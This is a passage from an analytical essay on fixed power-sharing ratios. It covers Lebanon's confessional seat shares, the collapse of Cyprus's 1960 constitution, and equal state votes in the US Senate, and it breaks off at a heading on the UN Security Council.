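
### How a temporary ratio lasted

The number of seats had to be a multiple of eleven to keep the six-to-five ratio exact. A chamber of 55 has 30 Christians and 25 Muslims, one of 66 has 36 and 30, and one of 99, the size of the last chamber elected before the war, has 54 and 45. Parliament could therefore grow without reopening the argument between the communities. But growth did not raise the Muslims' share. Between 55 seats and 99, they gained 20 seats while Christians gained 24.

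Spears's proposal depended on a census, but nobody had set a date for it. Khoury, who was president until 1952, kept postponing it. In 1946 the Najjadeh, a Sunni movement, asked for a census. Pierre Gemayel, who led the Christian Phalange party, answered that most emigrants owned property in Lebanon and paid taxes on it, so they had as much right to be counted as anyone.

Khoury's own policy was inconsistent. His nationality law of January 1946 required people of Lebanese origin to return permanently before they could become citizens, and he ruled out changing the ratio in the Christians' favour because of the outcry over Tabet's decree. That December, his foreign minister signed an agreement with Turkey to let emigrants apply from abroad again. The arrangement eventually ran from 1952 to 1958.

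As long as Christians and Muslims disagreed about whether to count emigrants, a census was a risk for both. Christians could lose seats if emigrants were left out, and Muslims could lose seats if they were included, so each side might prefer the existing ratio to a count on the other's terms. As the Muslim population grew, the risk fell mainly on Christians. Maktabi told The Nation that the fear is exaggerated and that a census "will not make a revolution".

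### Later estimates

Without a census, nobody knows how far the population had moved from the ratio by 1975. The government's estimate for 1956 was 54% Christian and 44% Muslim, which would have made the seats almost exactly proportional. Critics contested the estimate because it came from the records of a welfare programme that tended to miss Muslims living far from Beirut, according to the Library of Congress. After the 1950s the statistical office stopped publishing figures by sect.

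The next estimate in the Library of Congress's study, made by the US Central Intelligence Agency in 1986, put Shia at 41% of the population, Sunnis at 27%, Druze at 7% and the three largest Christian churches at 24% together. According to the study, these figures are informed estimates at best. They describe the country after a decade of war and flight, so they can't be used to infer its makeup in 1975.

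More recent figures are higher for Christians. The Lebanese Information Center estimated 34% for 2011, according to Fanack, a website about the Middle East and North Africa. The voter lists of 2022 also gave 34%, according to L'Orient Today's *Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon's population*, which examines a much lower estimate. Voter lists omit everyone under 21, so they understate communities with more children, and they include Lebanese who live abroad. The civil registry has a similar problem because, according to *The Population of Lebanon*, it usually records people in their family's place of origin rather than where they live. Rabih Haber, who runs a statistics company in Beirut, told The Nation that his firm had counted every citizen, but he would not share the results.

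Even the 1932 baseline causes confusion. Annahar's *New report reveals substantial demographic changes in Lebanon* (2019) reports that the number of Muslims has grown by 785% since then and the number of Christians by 175%. It gives the 1932 population as 875,252, which leaves out most of the early emigrants, but its Christian share of 58.7% is roughly the share with them included. Jaulin's table gives a Christian share of 53.3% for the same population of 875,252. Mixing the two counts exaggerates the later Christian decline.

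According to all the estimates after 1956, Muslims had become a clear majority by the 1980s. The estimates don't show when that happened or how large the majority was just before the war.

### The crisis of 1958

The six-to-five ratio survived an earlier round of fighting. In el-Khazen's account, the crisis of 1958 began over how Arab Lebanon's foreign policy should be, a question the Pact had left vague. After the Suez war of 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was the most popular leader in the Arab world, and almost every major Sunni politician in Lebanon supported him. President Camille Chamoun, a Maronite, sided with the pro-Western Arab governments led by Iraq.

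Chamoun had also made enemies at home by wanting another term and by helping to defeat several powerful politicians in the 1957 elections. In 1958, the year Egypt and Syria merged, the Sunni leaders Saeb Salam and Rachid Karamé led an uprising against him. It ended when Fouad Chehab, a moderate Maronite acceptable to Nasser, became president and brought foreign policy into line with Egypt's, but the division of seats stayed the same.

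A change of president and foreign policy was enough to end the fighting in 1958, which is evidence against blaming the ratio alone for the later war. The comparison is imperfect because the gap between seats and population had probably grown by 1975, but other things had changed too. El-Khazen stresses that the crisis of 1958 could end with a deal between one Lebanese leader and one Arab leader. A settlement in the 1970s would have needed agreement from the Lebanese factions, about half a dozen radical Arab governments and as many Palestinian groups.

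### Whether the frozen ratio caused the war

Country Studies reports that many observers believe the war broke out because Lebanon's leaders could not agree on a division of power that matched the population. Muslims' share of seats stayed the same as their numbers grew. Christians held the presidency and a majority in parliament, and no rule required them to review the shares, so Muslims who wanted more power had little hope of getting it legally.

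Muslim leaders did demand a larger share of power, so the grievance was real. But the explanation does not explain well why war broke out when it did, because populations change slowly and the same grievance had existed for years without a war.

El-Khazen thinks Christian and Muslim leaders could have settled their differences over power if Muslim demands had not been tied to the Palestinian armed presence. Palestinian armed groups were attacking Israel from Lebanese territory, and in the Cairo Agreement of 1969 the government gave the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) a legal basis for its presence. Muslim leaders and the Lebanese left supported the PLO, but most Christian leaders saw it as a threat to the country's independence and, in his view, would not discuss power-sharing while that threat remained. Rival Arab governments made a settlement harder by backing different factions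 and fighting out their own disputes in Lebanon.

El-Khazen supports this with a Syrian-backed plan of February 1976, which offered Christians and Muslims equal numbers of seats and was followed by heavier fighting. But the offer came ten months into a war, when each side had new losses and fears. Its failure doesn't show that the same offer would have failed in 1970. El-Khazen is also much more critical of Muslim leaders than of Christian ones. He credits Christians with a willingness to share power, but the only concrete offer he describes is this wartime one.

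The demographic and Palestinian explanations are compatible, since in Powell's model sudden shifts in strength are more dangerous than gradual ones. Births and emigration changed the balance in Lebanon gradually, but the PLO's weapons changed it within a few years and were available to people who already had reason to resent the ratio. A scheduled review in the 1960s might have dealt with the seats before they became part of a dispute about an armed force, though it would not have removed that force.

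Inequality further complicates the demographic account, because Muslims did not all share the same complaint. The Shia made up 19.5% of residents in 1932, fewer than the Maronites or the Sunnis, and el-Khazen describes them as poorer and less organised than the other communities. In the 1970s the cleric Musa al-Sadr turned their grievances into a political movement. Moving seats from Christians to Muslims would not have settled how many the Shia should get, and the Sunnis had their own position to protect. Some writers on the left, such as Massoud Daher, saw the Pact as serving class interests as well as religious ones. El-Khazen rejects that reading but says little about the economy, so his account can't show that poverty mattered less than the PLO.

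The political scientist Elizabeth Picard, whom Jaulin cites, objects to the focus on numbers. She argues that adjusting the shares would not be enough to reform Lebanon, because it was not governed by simple majorities. Her example comes from after the war, when Christians were about 40% of the population and held half the seats. The electoral districts of 1992 and 1996 were drawn so that Muslim voters chose most of the Christian deputies, and Christians therefore lost the blocking power that their seats should have given them. Her argument also applies to the years before 1975. The 54 Christians in a chamber of 99 could have passed any ordinary law by voting together. But Khoury had won his majority in 1943 with the help of allies from mostly Muslim districts, and the main rivalry in that election was between two Maronites.

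Parliament's seats were divided among the communities, but the Maronites alone held the presidency. The president commanded the army, presided over the cabinet and supervised the civil service. In 1976 several Muslim leaders and the Druze leader Kamal Jumblatt wanted to reduce those powers and objected to any written rule that the president must be a Maronite. Equal representation in parliament would have moved only four or five of its 99 seats and left the president's powers unchanged.

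## Setting shares above population: Cyprus, 1960 to 1964

Unlike Lebanon's founders, who argued over whom to count, the founders of Cyprus set shares of seats that did not depend on population. Their constitution, reproduced in ICL's *Cyprus > Constitution* (1960), gives Greek Cypriots 70% of the seats in parliament and Turkish Cypriots 30%, and provides that this proportion "shall be independent of any statistical data". Turkish Cypriots were then 18.3% of the population.

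### The settlement of 1959

From 1955 Greek Cypriot guerrillas in the British colony of Cyprus fought for union with Greece, and many Turkish Cypriots responded by demanding partition. In February 1959 the Greek and Turkish governments met in Zurich and agreed on independence instead. The 27-point text, given in the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Basic Structure of the Republic of Cyprus*, rules out both union and partition. Britain accepted the agreement in London later that month, and the leaders of the two communities signed it.

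The result was a corporate consociation with only two groups. Citizens who belonged to neither group had three months to join one, so nobody was left outside the system in the way that Bosnia's Others are. The Armenian, Maronite and Latin communities joined the Greek side, according to Commonwealth Governance's *Constitution of Cyprus*.

Greek Cypriots elected the president and Turkish Cypriots the vice-president. The cabinet had seven Greek Cypriot and three Turkish Cypriot ministers, and the civil service and police were to have the same 70:30 ratio. The army of 2,000 was to be 60% Greek Cypriot and 40% Turkish Cypriot.

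Other protections did not depend on numbers. The president and the vice-president could each veto laws and cabinet decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security, with a few exceptions. Laws on taxes, municipalities and elections needed separate majorities of the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members voting. The five largest towns were to have separate Greek and Turkish municipalities.

The last of the 27 points made all of them "basic articles", which nobody could amend under the constitution. Parliament could amend the other provisions if two thirds of each community's members agreed.

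### The ratios and the 1960 census

The table uses the 1960 census figures in Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*, in which Greek Cypriots were 77% of the population and other minorities were 4.7%.

| Body | Greek Cypriot share | Representation ratio | Turkish Cypriot share | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, cabinet, civil service, police | 70% | 0.91 | 30% | 1.64 |
| Army | 60% | 0.78 | 40% | 2.19 |

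The deviation index was about 12% for parliament and 22% for the army, and all of this was mismatch from the start, not drift.

Turkish Cypriots had 15 of the 50 seats in parliament, but their proportional share would have been nine. The six extra seats mattered only when Greek Cypriots disagreed among themselves. If each community voted as a bloc, the 35 Greek Cypriot members could pass any ordinary law, whether 15 or nine members opposed them. Turkish Cypriot members could veto tax laws however many seats they held, because those laws needed a majority of the Turkish Cypriot members who voted. With everyone voting, a united Turkish Cypriot bloc of 15 needed 11 Greek Cypriot allies to pass an ordinary law, while a bloc of nine would have needed 17.

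In the civil service, by contrast, each percentage point of a community's quota meant jobs for its members. Relative to population, Turkish Cypriots were entitled to 1.8 times as many posts as Greek Cypriots.

### Shares that came from outside powers

Turkish Cypriots, who made up less than a fifth of the population, could hardly have won these terms by themselves. Their bargaining strength came from Turkey, whose coast is much closer to Cyprus than Greece is and whose army was far stronger than any force on the island. Britain, the colonial power, wanted to keep military bases. According to *Independence Postponed*, talks about those bases were the main reason independence took eighteen months. Greece supported the Greek Cypriots but was Turkey's ally in NATO.

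These three states also guaranteed the independence, territory and constitution of Cyprus in the Treaty of Guarantee. Article IV of the treaty, included in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Draft Treaty Concerning the Establishment of the Republic of Cyprus*, reserves each guarantor's right to act alone to restore the settlement if the three can't act together.

A share that depends on a patron is only as secure as the expectation that the patron will act, and the two communities may judge that differently. Suppose that in a fight for control of the state, Turkish Cypriots would have a 10% chance of winning alone and a 60% chance with Turkish troops. If Greek Cypriots think Turkey is 20% likely to intervene, they put the Turkish Cypriots' chance of winning at 20%. If Turkish Cypriots think intervention is 80% likely, they put it at 50%. If fighting would also lose each side the equivalent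 of a 10% share, Greek Cypriots would concede up to 30%, but Turkish Cypriots would insist on at least 40%. No division would then satisfy both, even though neither community's own strength had changed.

### Four disputes, 1960 to 1963

The communities were arguing about the civil service ratio before independence. A commission of seven Greek Cypriots and three Turkish Cypriots had to decide which community would fill each vacancy. Its decisions needed an absolute majority that included at least two Turkish Cypriot votes. If it could not reach one, it had to send the question to the Supreme Constitutional Court, which had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral foreigner as president.

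President Makarios, the Greek Cypriot archbishop who led the new state, complained in a memorandum of November 1963 that some posts stayed vacant because the commission could find no qualified Turkish Cypriots, even after lowering the requirements (Makarios (1963), in *Suggested Measures for Facilitating the Smooth Functioning of the State*). He was arguing for a change, so his examples are selective, but raising the Turkish Cypriot share was bound to cause resentment. If a service of 10,000 people were 20% Turkish Cypriot, and the government wanted to reach 30% without dismissing anyone or adding posts, Turkish Cypriots would have to replace the next 1,000 Greek Cypriots to leave. The constitution also applied the ratio to every grade "so far as this will be practically possible", so Greek Cypriots could use that wording to excuse delay, and Turkish Cypriots had reason to suspect them of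 it.

The dispute over the army was about how to organise it, not the 60:40 ratio. The cabinet voted for mixed units, but the vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, wanted separate Greek and Turkish units and used his veto, so the army remained ineffective. Makarios thought this did no great harm, since the state could hardly afford 2,000 soldiers. But the veto left the republic without a functioning joint army while armed groups survived in both communities.

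Turkish Cypriot members used their separate majority to defeat tax legislation, and for several months the state had no tax law. Eventually parliament taxed only non-citizens, while the Greek and Turkish communal chambers each taxed their own community, which gave the island three income tax systems. Makarios complained that Turkish Cypriots did not object to the tax bills themselves and were blocking them for unrelated reasons. He was probably right that they were using the veto as leverage, but they had few other ways to make the government carry out the provisions that favoured them.

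The separate municipalities were one of these provisions. The president and the vice-president had to agree on the boundaries in each town but failed to. Küçük proposed measuring the street frontage each community owned and assigning each street to the community with more. Makarios replied that many Turkish Cypriot owners had Greek Cypriot tenants and vice versa, and that the resulting areas would be scattered across the town. The constitution required the two men to review the whole arrangement within four years, by August 1964. Makarios, who had come to see separate municipalities as a step towards partition, refused to wait.

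According to *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, each community came to believe that the other was breaking the constitution to defeat it, and used this belief to justify arbitrary measures of its own.

### The thirteen proposals

On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. He wrote that "the right of veto should be abandoned", and that the communities' shares of the civil service, police and army should be changed "in proportion to the ratio of the population". He gave this ratio as 81.14% to 18.86%. These add up to 100%, so he must have left out the other minorities or counted them with the two main communities. The shares would change gradually, through normal appointments, so that nobody lost a job.

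He also wanted to abolish the separate majorities, municipalities and courts. One proposal would have raised the vice-president's status by letting him stand in for an absent president. Another would have let the whole parliament elect its Turkish Cypriot vice-president, so the Greek Cypriot majority could have chosen which Turkish Cypriot held the post.

Makarios left the 70:30 division of parliament alone. That was a small concession, because without the vetoes and separate majorities a united Greek Cypriot bloc could have passed any ordinary law. He argued that Turkish Cypriots would still be adequately protected, since the vice-president could ask the Supreme Constitutional Court to annul discriminatory laws. This argument is reasonable for taxes and licences but weaker for foreign policy and defence, because an alliance or a decision about where to station troops can endanger a community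 without legally discriminating against it.

The constitution also offered no legal way to adopt his main proposals. The vetoes, the separate majorities, the municipalities and the civil service ratio all came from the Zurich points, so parliament could not have amended them even by a unanimous vote. According to Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, the proposals badly damaged Turkish Cypriot confidence in power-sharing.

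### December 1963 and the empty seats

Turkey rejected the proposals, and the Turkish Cypriot leadership then did the same, according to the Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question*. Fighting between the communities broke out in late December. On 30 December Küçük declared the constitution dead.

Turkish Cypriots then disappeared from the government, parliament and civil service, and the two sides still disagree about why. The Government of Cyprus says that their leaders followed a Turkish policy of partitioning the island. Turkish and Turkish Cypriot accounts say that violence drove them out. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York* says that attacks forced them into enclaves for their safety. *The Excuse of State Necessity And Its Implications on the Cyprus Conflict* (2004) puts both "withdrawal" and "ejection" in quotation marks.

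Both accounts can be partly true. Küçük had said that the two communities could not work together and that people could call the result partition if they liked, which suggests that some leaders did not want to return. But a clerk whose office lay across a front line had good reason to stay home whatever the leaders wanted. The difference matters legally because a government has a weaker claim to act without its partner if it drove that partner out.

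### The Ibrahim judgment

The remaining institutions could not work as the constitution required. Parliament had no Turkish Cypriot members to provide separate majorities, and the president had no vice-president to sign laws with him. In July 1964 the Greek Cypriot members passed a law that merged the two highest courts into a new Supreme Court.

In Attorney-General v Ibrahim, the attorney-general appealed to the new court against the release on bail of several Turkish Cypriots charged with armed insurrection, as Cyprus Mail's *the law of necessity in cyprus* (2022) recounts. To hear the appeal, the judges first had to decide whether their own court was lawful. According to the text published by Cyprus Law Reports (1964), they ruled unanimously that the constitution should be read as containing a doctrine of necessity. This doctrine lets the state depart from the constitution when it has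 no other way to keep functioning, but only in proportion to the need and only while the emergency lasts.

The judgment kept courts open and laws in force for people who had not caused the crisis. It also gave Greek Cypriots much of what they had failed to obtain by agreement. Varnava (2015) describes the restructuring of the state between 1964 and 1967 as implementing the thirteen points. The emergency has not ended, and according to Politis' *Doctrine of Necessity Still Underpins Cyprus State, 62 Years On*, the state still relies on the doctrine to operate without Turkish Cypriots.

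A 1985 amendment kept the 70:30 ratio when it enlarged parliament to 80 seats, 56 for Greek Cypriots and 24 for Turkish Cypriots, although the Turkish Cypriot seats had been empty since 1963. The constitution protects the ratio by requiring two thirds of each community's members to approve a change in the number of seats, but parliament passed the amendment without Turkish Cypriot approval.

### Why the settlement failed

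The ratios certainly caused resentment, but their unfairness does not fully explain the disputes. Only one of the four, over the civil service, was about a ratio. The others concerned vetoes, army units and town boundaries. Bosnia's constitution is still in force even though its Croats had a higher representation ratio in 1995 than Turkish Cypriots had in parliament in 1960. The UN mediator Galo Plaza, who called the 1959 arrangement "a constitutional oddity" in 1965, also criticised the minority vetoes as disproportionate, according to the Government of Cyprus' *The Cyprus Question a brief introduction*.

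The ban on amendments explains more, because even a compromise on the municipalities or the civil service would have needed a new agreement outside the constitution. Makarios fits the pattern that Elkins and colleagues found among leaders who can't amend a constitution. Still, allowing amendments with the consent of both communities would have helped only if they could agree, and allowing the majority to amend alone would have removed the guarantee. A drafter could have made the vetoes and the principle of power-sharing hard to change, while letting the two communities jointly amend the civil service percentages and town boundaries.

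Neither community had designed the constitution. Makarios wrote that he had "no alternative but to sign" the agreement in London. Cypriots helped draft the full text, but they had to follow the Zurich points exactly. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *The role of “smallness” in the Cyprus constitutional breakdown of 1963* calls this a "Zurich straitjacket". It made the text easier to disown. Lack of consent can't be the whole explanation either, since Bosnia's constitution has lasted even though voters never approved it. But Bosnia had foreign troops and an international official to enforce the settlement, whereas two of Cyprus's three guarantors backed opposite sides.

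The political aims that the settlement had ruled out probably mattered most. Many Greek Cypriots still wanted union with Greece, many Turkish Cypriots still wanted partition, and both had armed groups. Makarios said on the eve of independence that the end of the armed struggle marked the beginning of new Greek struggles. Leaders who expect a settlement to be temporary have less reason to compromise over a tax bill. Papastylianos, in *The Cypriot Doctrine of Necessity within the Context of Emergency Discourse*, likewise attributes the crisis to the main political actors' strategic use of the constitution. The rules still mattered, because the vetoes and unfilled posts gave both sides grievances to use against each other.

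The guarantors did not restore the 1960 shares. Turkish aircraft bombed Cypriot villages in August 1964. In 1974, after a Greek Cypriot coup aimed at union with Greece, Turkey invaded as a guarantor, and the island has been divided ever since.

### Later plans and the talks of 2026

Later negotiators moved from communal ratios within one state towards a federation of two. The UN plan of 2004 would have split the federal Senate equally and divided the lower house by population, with at least a quarter of its seats for each side. Communities would have been equal in the Senate and citizens represented proportionally in the lower house, two principles that the 70:30 ratio had blurred. Greek Cypriot voters rejected the plan, and another round of talks failed in Switzerland in 2017.

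In December 2025 the Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, and the Turkish Cypriot leader, Tufan Erhürman, agreed to seek a solution with "political equality", the first time since 2020 that the two sides' leaders had explicitly said so (Cyprus Mail's *UN sees renewed opportunity for progress on Cyprus talks, says Guterres* (2026)). Christodoulides wants to restart the talks where they stopped in 2017, while Erhürman first wants agreement on a four-point method, according to Philenews' *Τι χωρίζει Χριστοδουλίδη και Έρχιουρμαν πριν την άφιξη Γκουτέρες*.

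By September 2026 the UN had compiled a record of points on which the sides had previously converged, to be released once negotiations resume (Cyprus Mail's *Holguin to return to Cyprus in October* (2026)). Formal talks had not restarted by 30 November, when the office of UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced that he would host both leaders in New York on 10 December, three weeks before the end of his term.

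## Protecting shares from amendment: equal votes in the US Senate

Cyprus's constitution banned any amendment of its basic articles and broke down within four years. The US Constitution protects each state's equal vote in the Senate almost as strictly, since no amendment can take it away without that state's consent. This rule is still in force, although state populations are far more unequal than at the founding.

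### How the small states won equal votes

Delegates met in Philadelphia in 1787 to revise the Articles of Confederation, which gave every state one vote in Congress. The Convention also voted by state. This helped the small states, because equal voting in Congress would remain if the talks failed, and no new rule could pass without a majority of the delegations.

The large states wanted both chambers of the new Congress to follow population. In *Saturday, June 30*, his notes of that day's debate, Madison records James Wilson of Pennsylvania's objections to equal votes in the Senate. Wilson estimated that seven of the thirteen states, a majority, held only 24/90 of the people, or 27%. He asked whether the government was "for men, or for the imaginary beings called States". Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut replied that the few needed a check to protect them from the many, and that the large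 states would be safe because population would decide the seats in the other chamber.

Gunning Bedford of Delaware threatened that if the large states dissolved the Confederation, the small ones would "find some foreign ally, of more honor and good faith". He added that he did not mean to intimidate anyone. Two weeks later, according to Madison's *Saturday, July 14*, Luther Martin of Maryland said he would rather have two confederacies than one without equal votes in at least one chamber.

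A vote on 2 July ended in a tie, so the Convention appointed a committee. Roger Sherman of Connecticut suggested to the committee that each state have an equal vote, but that a decision pass only if the states in favour also contained a majority of the people. This would have given the small states a veto without letting them outvote most of the population. The committee gave the proposal little attention, according to records that the Quill Project reproduces. On 14 July Charles Pinckney of South Carolina proposed a compromise Senate of 36 seats, with five for Virginia and one for Delaware. The proposal lost by six states to four.

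Equal votes passed on 16 July by five states to four, with the Massachusetts delegates split two against two. If Massachusetts, one of the largest states, had voted no, the tie would have defeated the plan. According to Madison's *Saturday, July 7*, Elbridge Gerry, one of the two Massachusetts delegates who supported it, had already said that he would rather agree to equality "than have no accommodation". Teaching American History's *Monday, July 16* reports that delegates from the large states met the next morning, could not agree on whether the point was worth losing the whole constitution over, and made no plan to resist. The large states accepted equal votes, so nobody knows whether Delaware would have looked for a foreign ally.

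### The clause in Article V

Two days before the signing, Sherman worried that three fourths of the states might one day abolish particular states or take away their equality in the Senate. He proposed a ban on this and on interference in a state's "internal police", meaning its internal government. Madison records in *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* that he warned every state would then want its own exception. The proposal lost eight states to three. Sherman then moved to delete the whole article on amendments, and lost again. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania proposed only the part about the Senate, and the Convention accepted it without debate. Madison attributed this to "the circulating murmurs of the small States".

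The Constitution Annotated's *Article V* (2022) describes the ordinary procedure, in which two thirds of each chamber of Congress propose an amendment and three fourths of the states ratify it. Two thirds of the states can also ask for a convention to propose amendments, but this has never happened. Ratification takes 38 of the 50 states, so any 13 can block it. The 13 least populous states had 4.4% of the population at the 2020 census.

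The clause on equal votes lets a single state block an amendment that would deprive it of an equal vote in the Senate, whereas blocking an ordinary amendment takes 13 states. Giving California a third senator would require the consent of the other 49 states, because none of them would still have an equal vote. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* contrasts this clause with the Constitution's ban on amendments affecting the slave trade, which allowed no exceptions but expired in 1808. The Senate clause is permanent, though a state can waive its protection.

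Equal votes would probably have survived without the clause. Thirteen states can block an amendment, and in 2020, 33 states had fewer people than the average state and would have lost seats under a proportional system. The clause matters more to one state that the other 49 might target, which was the danger Sherman described.

### Measuring the drift

*Senate Countermajoritarianism* (Evans, 2024) gives the 1790 populations of the largest and smallest states and the 27% figure. The other entries are calculations from the 1790 and 2020 censuses.

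| Measure | 1790 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Population of largest state ÷ smallest | 13.9 | 68.5 |
| Smallest share of people whose states elect a majority | 27% | 18% |
| Representation ratio, smallest state | 5.0 | 11.5 |
| Representation ratio, largest state | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Deviation index | 27% | 36% |

In 1790 the largest state was Virginia and the smallest was Delaware. In 2020 they were California and Wyoming. Virginia's population figure includes Kentucky, which became a separate state in 1792. Without Kentucky, the 1790 ratio of largest to smallest population falls to 12.7.

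The familiar ratio between the populations of the largest and smallest states has grown fivefold, but the deviation index has risen by only a third. Most of the mismatch therefore existed from the start, and Wilson had calculated its size before the first census. *Senate Democracy* projects that by 2040 only 30 senators will represent two thirds of Americans. That was almost true in 2020, when the 15 largest states had 66% of the population.

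### Effects on spending, parties and race

A small state's Senate votes are cheaper to win with federal money. A grant of $100 per resident would cost about $58 million in Wyoming and $4 billion in California, and each state has two votes. Frances Lee and Bruce Oppenheimer found in *Sizing Up the Senate* (1999) that small states receive more federal money per person and that their residents have closer contact with their senators. Evans cites two other studies with similar findings on spending. Some of the difference may have other causes, such as the extra miles of road per resident that a thinly populated state needs.

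Evans credited each senator with half of their state's population and examined every recorded Senate vote from 1789 to 2022. In about 12% of these votes, the side with more senators represented fewer people. The figure was 2% in 2013–14, when Democrats controlled the Senate, and nearly 40% in 2017–18, when Republicans did. Some small states, such as Delaware and Rhode Island, lean Democratic, but in recent decades equal representation has helped Republicans more often.

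Johnson and Miller (2022), whose work Evans summarises, recalculated more than 800 important votes since 1961 as if seats followed population more closely. Over 17% of the outcomes changed, mostly in the Democrats' favour, and the effect was strongest on divisive issues such as guns and abortion. But Evans points out that a Senate elected on different terms would have voted on different bills. Laws that reach a final vote often have large majorities, so the effect is easier to see at earlier stages.

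The filibuster lets a minority of senators block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. It usually adds to the advantage of a minority, but it can also let the minority party in the Senate stop a bill when its senators represent more people than the majority's do.

Evans also cites research showing that Latino voters increasingly live in large states, as Black voters did for a time, so their votes carry less weight in the Senate. Another study found senators from small states less supportive of policies that major civil rights groups favoured. That finding shows a difference in representation, but not which laws would have passed under another rule.

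### Arguments for and against equal votes

Defenders of equal votes say there would have been no union without them. Caleb Strong of Massachusetts supported the compromise because he expected the Union to dissolve without one. That was a good reason for the large states to accept the rule in 1787, but it justifies Delaware's equal vote better than Wyoming's. Congress admitted Wyoming and 36 other states later, and they received equal votes without having threatened to stay out of the original union.

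Sherman defended equal votes more as a protection for state governments than for small states. He thought these governments could not survive without "a negative in the General Government". Two weeks earlier, Ellsworth had also said that he relied on the state governments to preserve his rights, and Rufus King of Massachusetts had replied that the Constitution could protect states' rights expressly, as the union of England and Scotland had protected Scotland's. Sherman's argument has been weaker since 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment moved the election of senators from state legislatures to voters.

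Defenders also argue that fixed shares in general provide stability, because nobody has to fight over them again after every census. They do, but a rule can also remain in place because the people it disadvantages have no way to reopen it.

Critics object that the Senate gives citizens unequal weight. Evans quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who called the system a "profound violation of the democratic idea of political equality". The New Republic's *The Infernal Senate* blames "fifty unequal stars" for the defeat of laws on wages, health insurance and aid to cities.

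In 1787 Madison agreed that a threatened interest deserved a constitutional defence, but he thought the delegates had chosen the wrong interest to protect. He said the states were divided mainly between North and South, chiefly because of slavery rather than size. He had considered a plan to count only free inhabitants for one chamber, which would have favoured the North, and all inhabitants for the other, which would have favoured the South.

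### Ways round the clause

One proposal is to amend the Constitution twice, first to delete the clause protecting equal votes and then to change how many seats each state has. The first amendment would leave every state with two senators, so supporters can argue that it deprives no state of its equal vote. The Constitution Annotated rejects this plan because a state would still lose its equal vote without its consent. The objection is persuasive, since otherwise the clause would give no protection against a majority willing to pass two amendments. Even if courts allowed the plan, 38 states would have to ratify each amendment.

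A second approach would keep the Senate's seats as they are but reduce its powers. An amendment could let the House of Representatives overrule the Senate, much as the British House of Commons has been able to overrule the House of Lords on most laws since 1911. The wording of the clause seems to permit this, because it guarantees equal votes but not any particular powers. Opponents can reply that an equal vote in a powerless chamber is worth little, and that the small states bargained for more. This amendment would also need ratification by 38 states.

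The legal scholar Eric Orts has proposed a statute that would give each state at least one senator and distribute the rest by population, leaving California with 12. He argues that Article V limits only amendments, and that Congress can use its power to protect voting rights. The main objection is that a statute can't override the Constitution, which explicitly gives every state two senators in both Article I and the Seventeenth Amendment. It would also be odd if Congress could do by simple majority what the Constitution forbids even an amendment to do. This is legally the weakest of the proposals, although it wouldn't need ratification by the states.

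### Changing the balance by admitting states

Congress can change the balance between parties or regions without amending the clause, because it can admit new states by ordinary law. Madison warned in July 1787 that the "evil" of equal votes would grow with every new state. Gerry wanted to guarantee that new states would never have more House members than the original ones, but lost by five states to four. Sherman had told him there was no probability that future states would outnumber the existing ones, though states admitted since then now outnumber the original ones by nearly three to one.

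Before the Civil War, slave and free states kept their numbers of senators equal through the admission of new states. Weingast (2002), in *American Civil War Project*, calls this the balance rule. Each side had eight states by 1796, and Congress then admitted states in pairs, such as Maine and Missouri, until 1850. With half the senators, the South could block laws against slavery even as the North's population grew faster. Evans and Hoffman, who studied Senate votes of the period, also consider the chamber's apportionment particularly important for legislation.

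After the South left, Republicans used the admission of new states for party advantage. Nevada became a state in 1864, when a House seat represented about 127,000 people. Stewart and Weingast (1992), in *Stacking the Senate, Changing the Nation*, estimate that Nevada had between 21,000 and 26,000 people. Under the usual population test, it would have waited until 1970, according to a passage of theirs quoted in ThinkProgress' *How Abraham Lincoln Rigged the Senate for Republicans*. Congress passed the law for Colorado's admission in March 1875, the day before Democrats took control of the House. It left out New Mexico, which had more than twice Colorado's population in 1870, according to Bunk.

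In 1889 and 1890, Congress admitted North Dakota, South Dakota, Montana, Washington, Idaho and Wyoming. Their 12 senators made up 14% of the chamber, but the six states had about 2% of the country's people at the 1890 census. Washington Monthly attributes the division of Dakota into two states to the Republican victory of 1888. The Democratic president, Grover Cleveland, signed the law for the first four states, probably because a veto would have gained him almost nothing before his Republican successor took office.

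Stewart and Weingast reconstructed Congress as if each territory had entered only when it had enough people for an average House district. Their reconstructed Congress is more Democratic than the real one. But under their test, South Dakota and Washington would have entered before 1889, so not all of the new states were admitted prematurely. The Republican advantage also did not always last, since Nevada often deserted the party later in the century.

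### What the Civil War implies

The Senate clause survived the Civil War, but no similar clause protected the balance between free and slave states, which mattered most to slaveholders. In the 1850s the Democrats failed to admit Kansas as a slave state, and by 1860 there were 18 free states and 15 slave states. The South had lost its veto in the Senate, even though each southern state still had two senators.

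Weingast sees the secession of eleven slave states as the result of a commitment problem. Abraham Lincoln promised to leave slavery alone where it existed but opposed its expansion, so the South could not regain its half of the Senate. Even if Lincoln kept his word, he could not bind the next president. This explains why slaveholders distrusted a moderate promise. But they had also just lost a presidential election, and might have seceded even if the Senate had still been evenly divided.

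The clause's guarantee of equal votes gave the defeated states little protection after the Civil War. Congress left them without senators, in some cases for years. The last of them, Georgia, returned in 1870.

*Self-Enforcing Constitutions* argues that, except on the issue of slavery, American democracy could sustain itself by about 1800, and that it could do so again for white men after the Civil War. By 1860 that exception covered nearly four million enslaved people, who had no vote in the states whose senators kept the balance. The veto helped keep them enslaved as well as helping to hold the Union together.

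## Giving members a veto over their own demotion: the UN Security Council

Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block any amendment to the UN Charter, whereas a single US state can block only the loss of its own equal vote in the Senate. The Council can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 UN member states has one vote, elects the Council's other ten members for two-year terms.

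### The bargain at Yalta and San Francisco

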